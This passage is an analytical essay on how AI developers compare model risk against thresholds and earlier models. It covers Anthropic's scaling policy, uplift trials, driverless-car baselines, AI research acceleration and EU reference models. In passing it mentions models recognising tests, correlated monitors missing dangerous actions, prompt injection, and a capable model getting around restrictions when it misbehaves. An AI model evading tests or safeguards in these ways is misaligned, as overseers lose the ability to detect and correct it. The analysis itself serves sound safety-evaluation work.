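The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve a report. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board, must both explicitly approve the report. This makes the marginal-risk argument harder to use, but no level of absolute risk obliges the board or the Trust to refuse.

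An appendix lists the cases in which Anthropic would delay. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and no competitor is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Delay until its own risk reduction is at least as good as theirs |
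| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The first row of the table retains something close to a ceiling on risk, but whether it applies depends on the position of Anthropic's rivals. If a rival is close behind and has weak safeguards, neither commitment to delay applies. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in cases the table doesn't cover.

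### GovAI's criticisms and partial approval

The old policy started from strong safeguards and allowed Anthropic to weaken them if rivals fell short. As Williams and Freund point out, the new one starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if Anthropic has a clear lead. Both policies depend on what rivals do, but when Anthropic lacks good evidence about that, it now defaults to the weaker safeguards instead of the strong ones.

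Williams and Freund think Anthropic is more likely to release models with unacceptable risks now that it has dropped its pause commitment. Breaking that commitment would have drawn public scrutiny, and an actual pause would have been a credible warning to governments. A report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies release will not have the same effect. They also fear that other companies will weaken their commitments without publishing reports like Anthropic's new ones. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Williams and Freund would have liked more commitments that don't depend on rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for safety goals.

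They nevertheless ended up more positive than they began. They had never thought a pause likely, and the exception had always made it conditional. If Anthropic had left the promise in place and later used the exception, it would have had a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They would rather a company admit its constraints than leave in place a commitment it won't follow. They also welcome the reports, which cover models used only inside the company, and note that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard.

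Honesty about constraints is a good reason to prefer the new policy to a promise Anthropic would have broken, but a weaker reason to prefer it to one that outsiders could enforce. Relatedly, Williams and Freund say that Anthropic should, by its own logic, push harder for regulation.

### Confidence that the evidence doesn't support

Statements of absolute risk are useful only if they are accurate, and Anthropic's first reports under the new policy give reasons for doubt. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low. METR (2026), an independent AI evaluator, reviewed that argument with access to unpublished material and concluded that the report did not adequately support it.

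In August, Anthropic disclosed that 133 million exchanges with contractors had run without its bioweapon filters over eleven months. It also downgraded the safety verdict it had given itself in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that the company had not noticed the gap earlier, and that its rating for misaligned models in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it was less confident about Model 2, an unreleased system, than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in capability.

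The ratings are in words, so nobody can check them against a numerical ceiling. A "low" risk would exceed a ceiling of one in 1,000 if "low" means one in 100, but not if it means one in 10,000. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August calls unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", and supports this with four claims that rate the possibility as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together, these claims provide less support for the stronger rating if they could all be wrong for the same reason, such as a model recognising when it is being tested.

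Nobody supplies the numbers because they are statistically hard to establish. If a test finds no harm in n independent trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of harm is about 3/n. Showing that a failure happens less than once in a million uses therefore takes about three million trials without a failure, under the same conditions as real use. Such trials are impossible for an event that could happen only once.

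Aviation engineers can't observe a rate of one in a billion either, so they calculate it from the parts. If an aircraft has three independent hydraulic systems, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is one in a billion. A developer might try the same calculation with three monitors that each miss 1 in 1,000 dangerous actions. But if the monitors were trained on similar data, they may all miss the same actions, and the three together could miss as many as 1 in 1,000, a million times the calculated rate.

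Defenders of a ceiling can reply that the developer is responsible for resolving this uncertainty. A Seldonian algorithm returns no solution when it has too little evidence, and by the same reasoning a company shouldn't release a model it can't show is below the limit. This reply is consistent, but a ceiling of one in a million would then rule out every advanced model, including safe ones. A ceiling works better for harms frequent enough to count, such as successful attempts to get past a filter. For the rarest disasters, it mainly puts the burden of proof on the developer.

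### Stopping while others go on

Anthropic's own objection is that a ceiling may stop only the developers who respect it. But as in the earlier race example, a developer that drops out raises the total risk only if it was sufficiently more likely than its rivals to align its system, and the developer usually makes that estimate itself.

The objection also leaves out the option of a temporary delay. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic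 hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

A cautious developer can therefore slow down without leaving the race. But Anthropic named no level of risk that would require a delay or end one, and it decides for itself whether its progress is satisfactory. Nolan also reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months, some arguing that it has pushed the industry closer to having AI models build their own successors.

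A ceiling that binds every developer would remove most of the objection. Anthropic says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue for their systems' safety and whether the arguments are adequate. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for laws that require risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the speed of development, though he considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". National laws would still leave developers in other countries free to continue, and one of Amodei's reasons against stopping is the danger that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first.

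## Whether the comparator can be measured

A claim that a system is no worse than its comparator requires evidence about the comparator, gathered under the same conditions, even though comparison is meant to avoid the difficulty of measuring absolute risk. Researchers have tried to gather such evidence for novices doing biology, human drivers, and AI research done without AI help.

### Novices with and without a model

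Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the comparison tools. Studies of biological risk usually give one group a model and another group only the internet, then score what each produces.

In 2024 the RAND Corporation published the results of an early exercise in which teams planned biological attacks on paper. Teams with a language model did not produce significantly better plans than teams with only the internet. In a planning trial that Anthropic ran before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, novices with the model scored about 2.5 times as high as novices with only the internet. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, note that Anthropic's uplift trials contributed to its decision to apply stricter safeguards to that model. They add that earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants. In a group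 that small, one or two unusually able people can change the ratio a lot.

Planning on paper is also easier than laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by the research organisation Active Site with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that stand in for the steps of producing a virus. All of them could use the internet, but only a randomly chosen half could use language models. These were the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

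| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the last of these differences is statistically significant. For the core tasks, the 95 per cent interval on the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

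The result is this vague because the planners misjudged the comparator. They assumed 18.8 per cent of the internet group would finish the core tasks, against 40.4 per cent of the group with models. Experts and professional forecasters, surveyed separately, predicted 12 and 27 per cent. With a true rate nearer 7 per cent, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

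Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that using models makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The models probably helped somewhat, but these figures apply to novices using models from mid-2025, and much stronger models have appeared since.

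Zhang and colleagues found a far larger effect with models of the same generation, on biology problems done at a computer. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between working with and without models. Another 47, who had scientific training and could program, mostly did one task each, either with or without models. The size of the benefit depended on the comparator.

| Comparator for novices with models | Result |
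|---|---|
| Novices with the internet only | 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) |
| Experts with the internet only | Novices better on three of four benchmarks |
| The models working alone | Novices often worse |

The last row suggests that the novices didn't get as much help from the models as the models could give. Novices' uplift could grow as people learn to use models better, even if the models stayed the same.

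Both studies used a pre-AI baseline and gave their control groups no older models, so they don't show what a new release adds to the models people already have. Researchers could also give a control group the best models of 2023, the comparator in Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons, but only while someone keeps those models available.

Even a control group that uses the internet without AI now takes some effort to create. Hong and colleagues blocked language models on the participants' devices and on the network, but 4 of the 76 people in the control group still reported occasionally using AI tools. Zhang and colleagues had to steer their control group away from the AI summaries in Google's search results. Hardly anyone outside a study looks things up under such restrictions.

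### How good is the human baseline?

The experts in Zhang and colleagues' study had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and couldn't consult colleagues. The novices had ample time, up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. If the novices also had longer than the experts on the shared benchmarks, part of their lead may come from the extra time. An expert who had a day and could call colleagues would be harder to beat, and probably a more realistic comparator for judging whether a model replaces expertise.

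Comparisons between models and people often have weaknesses of this kind. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines used in evaluations of AI models and found shortcomings in their methods. A small sample alone can make a comparison inconclusive. Suppose a model scores 70 on a test, and five experts average 60 with a standard deviation of 15. The 95 per cent interval for the experts' true average runs from about 41 to 79, so the test doesn't show whether the model is better than a typical expert.

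*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers with a human baseline to state how many people took the test, how they were recruited, and how their test differed from the model's. A developer without a human baseline has to explain why, offer another reference point and justify it. This reporting helps readers judge how far to trust the comparison, though it doesn't improve a weak baseline.

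### Driverless cars and two kinds of driver

Road safety offers much better data, because people drive enormous distances and crash often enough for their crash rate to be measured. By March 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had covered about 221 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. It reports 47 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 94 per cent. That implies about 50 expected crashes and 3 actual ones. It also reports 82 per cent fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated.

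Three crashes are few enough for luck to matter. If the figure of 50 is exact, the 95 per cent interval for the reduction runs from about 82 to 99 per cent, so even the low end is a large reduction. Data from a single city are much weaker evidence. *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (CleanTechnica, 2026) reports that an average driver would have had roughly 1.2 such crashes over Waymo's mileage in Atlanta, where Waymo had none. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would also have had none about 30 per cent of the time.

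The expected figure of 50 is an estimate and requires adjustments, including one for road type. Suppose people have four crashes per million miles on city streets and one on motorways, and drive equal distances on each, for an average of 2.5. A driverless taxi that uses only city streets and has three crashes per million miles has a crash rate 20 per cent above that average, but 25 per cent below the rate for people on the same streets. Waymo therefore uses human crash rates for surface streets, which exclude motorways. Waymo (2023) also lists traffic, pedestrian density, weather and time of day among the conditions that a fair comparison should account for.

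Analysts also adjust for crashes that people never report. American rules require companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, but a person who scrapes a parked car may tell nobody. Suppose people have ten minor crashes per million miles and report six, while a driverless fleet has eight and reports them all. The raw records make the fleet look a third worse than human drivers, when it is actually a fifth better. An analyst can correct this by dividing the human figure by the share of crashes that people report, here 60 per cent, but has to estimate that share. If the estimate were 80 per cent, the adjusted human figure would be 7.5, and the fleet would still wrongly look worse.

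Analysts can avoid the estimate by leaving out crashes that a human driver would not normally report. Waymo used this method and counted two collisions in its first million driverless miles. Counts of serious injuries depend less on either correction, since people can seldom hide such injuries. This is one reason to trust the 94 per cent figure more than a comparison of all collisions.

Other companies' cars are harder to judge. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, explains in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* that US rules don't require companies to report how far their cars drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily but other companies don't, so outsiders can't calculate those companies' crash rates and compare them with the human rate, which is reasonably well known.

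All these figures use the average driver as the comparator, and that average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. It suits a regulator who wants to know whether the cars make roads safer, provided they replace a typical mix of drivers. A passenger choosing between a driverless taxi and a sober, attentive driver needs a different comparison.

The safety principles that the government writes under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for roads that are safer than they would be without the vehicles. Suppose that, over some distance, average drivers would have 50 serious crashes, careful drivers 20 and a driverless fleet 30. Replacing average drivers with the fleet would make the roads safer, but the fleet would still be less safe than careful drivers.

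The crash rate of careful drivers is much harder to measure than that of average drivers. Police may record that a driver in a crash was drunk, but nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so there is no crash rate for them. In 2022, Waymo built a computer model of a driver who is never impaired and always watches the road. In reconstructions of 16 fatal crashes, the model avoided the collision in 10 and Waymo's software avoided it in 12. A difference of two crashes is weak evidence that the software is safer than a careful driver, and Waymo designed both the software and its comparator.

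The road data still show how much safer than average careful drivers would have to be to match Waymo. They would need to have 94 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes, which seems unlikely because Waymo's count includes crashes that other road users caused, and careful people suffer those too. For airbag crashes, the required reduction is 82 per cent, and it is less clear whether careful drivers could achieve that.

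### Research without AI help

Researchers can keep measuring human drivers as the comparator for self-driving cars, because people will go on driving for years. AI companies, however, can no longer observe how their own research would go without AI.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for models that automate AI research, because faster research could quickly bring on all the other dangers. Models cross it if they can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if they cause "dramatic acceleration", in which AI capabilities improve at double the rate they would without significant AI help.

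Doubling the rate of progress means making as much progress in one year as in two years at the old rate. If better algorithms and more computing power together multiply a developer's effective resources by 9 in an ordinary year, those resources would grow by a factor of 81 in a year at the doubled rate. Doubling each researcher's productivity might speed up progress by much less.

Progress has to be double each of two comparators. The first is the fastest rate that Anthropic has seen sustained over at least three model generations without significant AI contributions. The second is the rate it would expect without those contributions. In these invented cases, the first rate is 15 points a year on a capability index.

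| What has happened | Rate now | Expected rate without AI help | Compared with the past | Compared with the expected rate | Both doubled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI help offsets a slowdown in everything else | 15 | 7 | 1.0 times | 2.1 times | No |
| AI help supplies all the extra speed | 30 | 15 | 2.0 times | 2.0 times | Yes |
| More staff and computing power supply most of it | 30 | 24 | 2.0 times | 1.25 times | No |

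Anthropic clarified the first case in July 2026, reasoning that if AI help only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, progress may continue at the same pace. The policy also requires that AI be plausibly responsible for much of the doubling and that the trend seem likely to bring further acceleration. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt so far to measure AI R&D acceleration from outside the company. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's staff spent 11 weeks studying internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewing about 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and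 October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, traces much of the uncertainty to how the benchmark index is scaled. METR's main benchmark analysis uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests, and estimates an acceleration of 1.9 times. Its interval of 1.5 to 2.8 allows only for uncertainty in each model's score. But the index has no natural unit, so whether ten points at the top represent as much progress as ten points lower down depends on how difficult the tests are assumed to be. Other assumptions, most of which fit the data about as well, give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

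The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Lorica reports that including other companies' models lowers METR's estimate to 1.4.

The choice of past period also affects how large a speedup appears. METR warned that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it is. If the company's normal rate was 20 points a year but the chosen period shows 15, a current rate of 30 looks like a doubling when it is a 50% increase. Epoch AI, which designed the original index, found that models trained to reason step by step improved two to three times as fast as earlier models. A past period that includes both kinds will have a slower trend than one with only reasoning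 models.

The past period wasn't free of AI help either, since Anthropic's staff were already using Claude to write code in 2025. An AI-free period would have to be earlier, when the models, computing power and staff were even less like today's. That leaves the second comparator, the rate to expect today without AI, which nobody can observe.

METR indirectly estimated how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for Anthropic's acceleration, and tentatively judged that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it by October. On the simplest reading, if the old rate was 1 and the new rate is 2, AI supplied 0.8 of the increase and other changes supplied 0.2. Progress without AI would then run at 1.2.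 The actual rate would be about 1.7 times that, which is less than the doubling measured against the past rate.

Employees' impressions don't settle the question. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. If half of a project's time is spent on work that speeds up twelvefold and the other half on waiting for training runs, the whole project is only about 1.8 times faster. Anthropic had used a staff survey in its February risk report, and METR objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

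Anthropic's public report in August put the effect of AI on its research below a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, with the possibility that the true figure might be higher, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. The uncertainty is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from the threshold of 2. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

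On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy allows this because an expected doubling counts as well as an observed one.

Counting expectations lets a company take precautions before the acceleration is large enough to show up in noisy data. But it replaces a past rate that is hard to measure with a forecast that outsiders can't check. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Under the policy, once the threshold is crossed, an outside reviewer must examine any heavily redacted risk report covering the models concerned. That reviewer would see nearly everything, but the public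 would still have to rely on the reviewer's judgement.

### Differences without a right answer

Every comparison so far needs some way to tell good outcomes from bad ones. MARIA, the framework of Chen and colleagues, does without one. Instead of counting errors, it uses three kinds of evidence that a computer can collect:

- **Predictability:** whether a system gives the same answer when someone repeats or rephrases the question.
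- **Capability:** how well and how quickly it performs, including how often it agrees with human reviewers.
- **Interaction:** how it does against the other system in games with automatic scoring, such as trying to change the other's mind.

One system beats another only if it is at least as good on every chosen measure and better on at least one. If neither beats the other, the two are incomparable, and the evaluators have to decide what further test might separate them.

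In the test case, a language model replaces one of two people who score applications. The model scored each application ten times, and its results were stable. It agreed with human reviewers less than they agreed with each other, and it changed how often a third person had to settle a disagreement. There were also signs of a mild shift in favour of large suppliers. Chen and colleagues describe these findings without giving figures.

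Measures like these can show that the new arrangement behaves differently, but not which arrangement is better. A reviewer who gives every application three out of five is perfectly predictable but doesn't separate good applications from bad ones. Low agreement between the model and the two people may mean that the model judges badly, or that it lacks a prejudice they share. Chen and colleagues assume that the old process is tolerable and that the AI won't introduce new kinds of risk that overwhelm existing safeguards. Safety assessments are often meant to find out whether the second assumption is true.

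A small amount of expert checking can work much better if both systems handle the same cases. Where they give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so their error rates can't differ by more than the share of cases on which they disagree. In the pharmacy example, the current process makes 40 harmful errors in 10,000 requests and the new system makes 25. If they make the same mistake on 10 requests, the current process makes 30 errors that the new system avoids, the new system makes 15 that the current process avoids, and they disagree on 45 requests.

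Experts need to examine only those 45 requests, not the other 9,955, to find the difference of 15. The standard error of the difference also falls, from about 8 with separate requests to about 6.7. But the experts never see the 10 shared errors, so the method doesn't show how many errors either system makes in total.

Evaluators can test a new system and its comparator on the same case when the task is writing a prescription, because the new system can propose one that no patient receives. They can't do this for a driverless car, whose movements change what happens next, or for a company's research programme, which runs only once.

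### What further measurement could settle

For biological uplift, the main obstacle is the size of the trial. If 6.6 per cent of an internet-only group succeeds at the core tasks, a trial needs about 250 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling. A third group using older models would show how much the new model improves on them, but that difference is probably smaller. If older models raised success to 10 per cent and the new one raised it to 13.2 per cent, each group would need more than 1,200 people. Recording the steps that people complete, as Hong and colleagues did, gives more information from fewer participants, but it doesn't show how many of them would eventually finish.

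If every driverless car company had to publish its mileage, outsiders could compare each fleet with average drivers. The careful driver used for comparison will still be a model, so an independent body would need to build it and check it against real drivers whom cameras or sensors show to be attentive.

The comparator is hardest to measure for AI research. A company could randomly assign some projects to teams that may use only older models, and compare how much they achieve. This would measure speed rather than rely on impressions, but it would slow those teams down. It would also miss effects that spread through the whole company, such as better shared software or competition for computing power. The company could also choose the index, the past period and the list of models before seeing the results, so that nobody could pick afterwards among estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9.

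Even then, the estimate might stay close to 2, so the policy would have to specify what happens when the evidence is unclear. If the threshold counted as crossed whenever the plausible range included 2, METR's benchmark results would have been enough to cross it under the comparison with past progress. If the whole range had to be above 2, Anthropic might have doubled its pace long before the rule took effect.

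## Whether comparison with earlier models keeps risk down

Even if a developer could measure risk accurately and show that each new model was at most slightly riskier than the last, risk could still rise a long way over many releases, because each model that passes becomes the comparator for the next. If a rule allows every model to be 2 per cent riskier than its predecessor, twelve releases can raise the risk by about 27 per cent (1.02¹² ≈ 1.27), and larger allowances compound much faster.

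| Worsening allowed per release | Highest risk after 12 releases | Highest risk after 36 releases |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.27 times the original | 2.0 times |
| 5% | 1.8 times | 5.8 times |
| 10% | 3.1 times | 31 times |

Additive slack is worse for rare disasters. If the first model causes a catastrophe once in a million uses, and each later release may add 10 in a million to that risk, the risk can reach 121 in a million after twelve such releases.

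Errors in the checks also add up. If each of twelve independent checks has a 5 per cent chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 per cent. If the checks aren't independent, the chance could be as high as 60 per cent, by the same bound that applies to repeated rounds of safe policy improvement. An error also has a lasting effect, because a model that wrongly passed sets the standard for its successor.

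These figures are upper limits. Some new models will be safer than the ones they replace, and a developer that used only half of each allowance would see about half the increase.

### Drift in drug trials

Medical researchers have long known about this kind of drift, which statisticians call biocreep. When an effective drug already exists, giving patients a placebo can be unethical, so a new drug may instead be tested in a non-inferiority trial, which allows it to be worse than the existing drug by no more than a set margin. Suppose the existing drug cures 80 per cent of patients, a placebo would cure 50 per cent, and the margin is 5 percentage points. If six new drugs were each compared with the one before, each could lose 5 points and pass its trial, yet the sixth would be no better than a placebo.

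Biocreep may be uncommon in practice. Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-creep in Non-inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated series of trials and found that biocreep was rare unless the existing drug's effect changed from one trial to the next, as an antibiotic's does when bacteria become resistant to it. The equivalent for AI would be a safety test that stops measuring what it used to measure.

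Designers of drug trials can limit the drift by comparing each new drug with the best existing one instead of the latest. An AI developer could likewise compare each new model with the safest earlier model. If the developer allowed an increase in risk of up to 2 per cent, risk could never be more than 2 per cent above the lowest level reached, however many releases followed. The developer would have to keep the old model running and retest it whenever the tests changed.

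An allowance of 2 per cent is also too small to check in most cases. The pharmacy's new system makes 25 harmful errors per 10,000 requests. If a successor were exactly as good, the chain would have to audit about 12 million requests for each system to have an 80 per cent chance of showing, with 95 per cent confidence, that the successor is at most 2 per cent worse. With only 10,000 requests each, the margin would have to be at least about 18 errors, or 70 per cent, to give the successor the same chance of passing. A successor that made 30 errors per 10,000 requests, a fifth more than before, would pass that test about half the time.

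### The EU's safe reference models

The European Union's guidance for the most advanced AI includes a comparison with earlier models. Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies whose models fall under the Act's rules on "systemic risk", which covers large-scale harm from the most capable models. The chapter lets these companies do less for a new model if it is about as safe as an accepted one, called a safe reference model.

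The comparison applies to one risk at a time, such as biological weapons or loss of control. A model can serve as the reference for a risk if it meets three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, or it has completed the full risk assessment, with the risks found acceptable and a report sent to the EU's AI Office.
2. The company knows enough about the model's design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
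3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think that the model's risks are unacceptable.

A company automatically meets the second condition for its own models. For anyone else's model, it meets the condition automatically only if it has everything it needs to carry out the full assessment itself, including the model's parameters. This mostly prevents a company from choosing a rival's closed model as its reference. By contrast, several companies' own frameworks let them consider rivals' models when they set safeguards.

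The new model then has to pass three tests against the reference:

1. After looking for risks, the company doesn't foresee any materially different way for the harm to come about.
2. The new model scores no higher on any relevant lightweight benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
3. The company knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reason to expect one.

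In the second test, a high score is a bad sign because these benchmarks measure dangerous abilities. The company must also leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge of the reference model.

If a model passes, the company gets four exemptions. It doesn't need independent outside evaluators to test the model for that risk before release, or to give such evaluators free access afterwards. If the model passes for every risk the company has identified, the company can skip the six-monthly report updates that its most capable models otherwise require. It also doesn't have to publish a summary of its report on the model. But it must still send the report to the AI Office and explain in it how both the reference model and the new model meet the criteria.

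If a reference model loses its status, for instance because new evidence shows that its risks are unacceptable, the company has six months to find another safe reference model that the new model matches or to complete everything it had skipped. Six months is a long time at the current pace of development. Anthropic, for example, released four major models between 24 July and 9 November 2026.

### Can a chain of references drift?

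Suppose model A completed the full assessment, and model B skipped outside evaluation because it was similar to A. If B could then serve as the reference for model C, and C for model D, the small differences the tests allow would add up, as they do in drug trials.

The first condition probably prevents this. A reference released since July 2025 must have undergone the full assessment, and the six-month rule describes the exempted work as parts of that assessment. On this reading, B hasn't done so, and the company must compare C with A or finish the work on B first, either of which stops C's risk from drifting through a series of partial assessments. But a company might argue that B has undergone all the assessment the Code required, and then the chain could continue indefinitely. Samwald and colleagues don't explicitly rule out that reading.

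The benchmark test also limits the exemptions, because a company's new flagship model almost always scores higher than the old one and so doesn't qualify. The exemptions are more useful for a cheaper or smaller version of an existing model.

When a model goes through the full assessment, the company has to apply something closer to a ceiling. For each major risk, it must define measurable tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and it may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. But the company writes these criteria itself, so risk could still drift upward if it relaxes them.

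The rule has other weaknesses. Samwald and colleagues don't say how large a "minor" increase may be. A model from before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if it never had a full assessment. The third test mainly concerns known differences, and a company is less likely to know of a difference it hasn't looked for.

Anthropic's own risk assessments, which are separate from the EU rule, show how a comparison can depend on an earlier model's rating. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 assessed the model's alignment risk partly by comparing it with Fable 5. Anthropic had rated Fable 5's alignment risk "very low", and Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying traits. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of alignment risk to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in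 cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had no warning of misalignment that severe from its audits before release. Even if the comparison between Opus 5 and Fable 5 was accurate, the conclusion about Opus 5 depended on the reliability of Fable 5's original rating.

Even full assessments can miss a gradual rise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, says that the scores usually go up a little and Anthropic then decides whether they have crossed a threshold. In one biology exercise, graders estimated that the work participants did with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5, released seven weeks earlier. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below the threshold for helping to create new biological weapons, but doubts that this approach will give warning before some later model crosses it.

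### No worse on which measure?

Developers also have to decide what counts as worse. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, released in June 2026, did slightly worse on alignment tests than Mythos Preview but better than most earlier Claude models. A strict rule of "no worse than the last model" would have blocked its release, while a rule that allowed small declines might have permitted it.

Most comparisons are more mixed. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the model handled long conversations about biological weapons better than Opus 5 but handled conversations about surveillance and influence operations worse. It did as well as Opus 5 or better on every reported test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. But when acting as an agent without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in production, it refused malicious requests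 less often than any other model tested. Because each model is better on some measures, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 would be incomparable under the MARIA framework.

A developer could require that no score fall significantly, but this would block many good models by chance. With 20 independent measures and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate on each, a model exactly as safe as its predecessor would fail at least one test 64 per cent of the time. Averaging the scores avoids most false alarms, but then an improvement on political balance could offset a decline on surveillance. A better rule would set strict limits for the few most serious harms and allow more variation elsewhere.

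### Better behaviour and higher risk

A new model can behave better than its predecessor on nearly every test and still be more dangerous. Anthropic said this of Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to a limited group of customers in April 2026. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes the model as apparently the best-aligned it had released, yet rates its overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic also thought the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released.

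Anthropic's main reason is that the model is much more capable, particularly at software engineering and cybersecurity, so it is better at getting around restrictions when it does misbehave. People also give it more work to do on its own. Anthropic's staff use it heavily for coding, generating data and other tasks, some of which would take a specialist hours or days. Transformer reports that the company compares the model to a mountain guide. Climbers hire skilled, careful guides to lead them into dangerous places, so a better guide's clients may face more danger than a novice guide's.

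Anthropic separately estimates how likely the model is to attempt something harmful and how likely an attempt is to succeed. If we also count how often people use the model, the calculation is

**expected incidents = number of tasks × rate of harmful attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds.**

Here is an invented case in which the second factor falls while the other two rise.

| | Older model | Newer model |
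|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1 million | 4 million |
| Rate of harmful attempts | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Harmful attempts | 100 | 200 |
| Attempts that succeed | 1% | 3% |
| Expected incidents | 1 | 6 |

The newer model makes harmful attempts half as often, but it causes six times as many incidents. To get back to one incident, the developer's safeguards would have to let through only 0.5 per cent of attempts, half the older model's share, even though the newer model is better at defeating them. Anthropic draws a similar lesson from Mythos Preview, saying that as capabilities grow, it must improve its protections at an accelerating pace to keep risks low.

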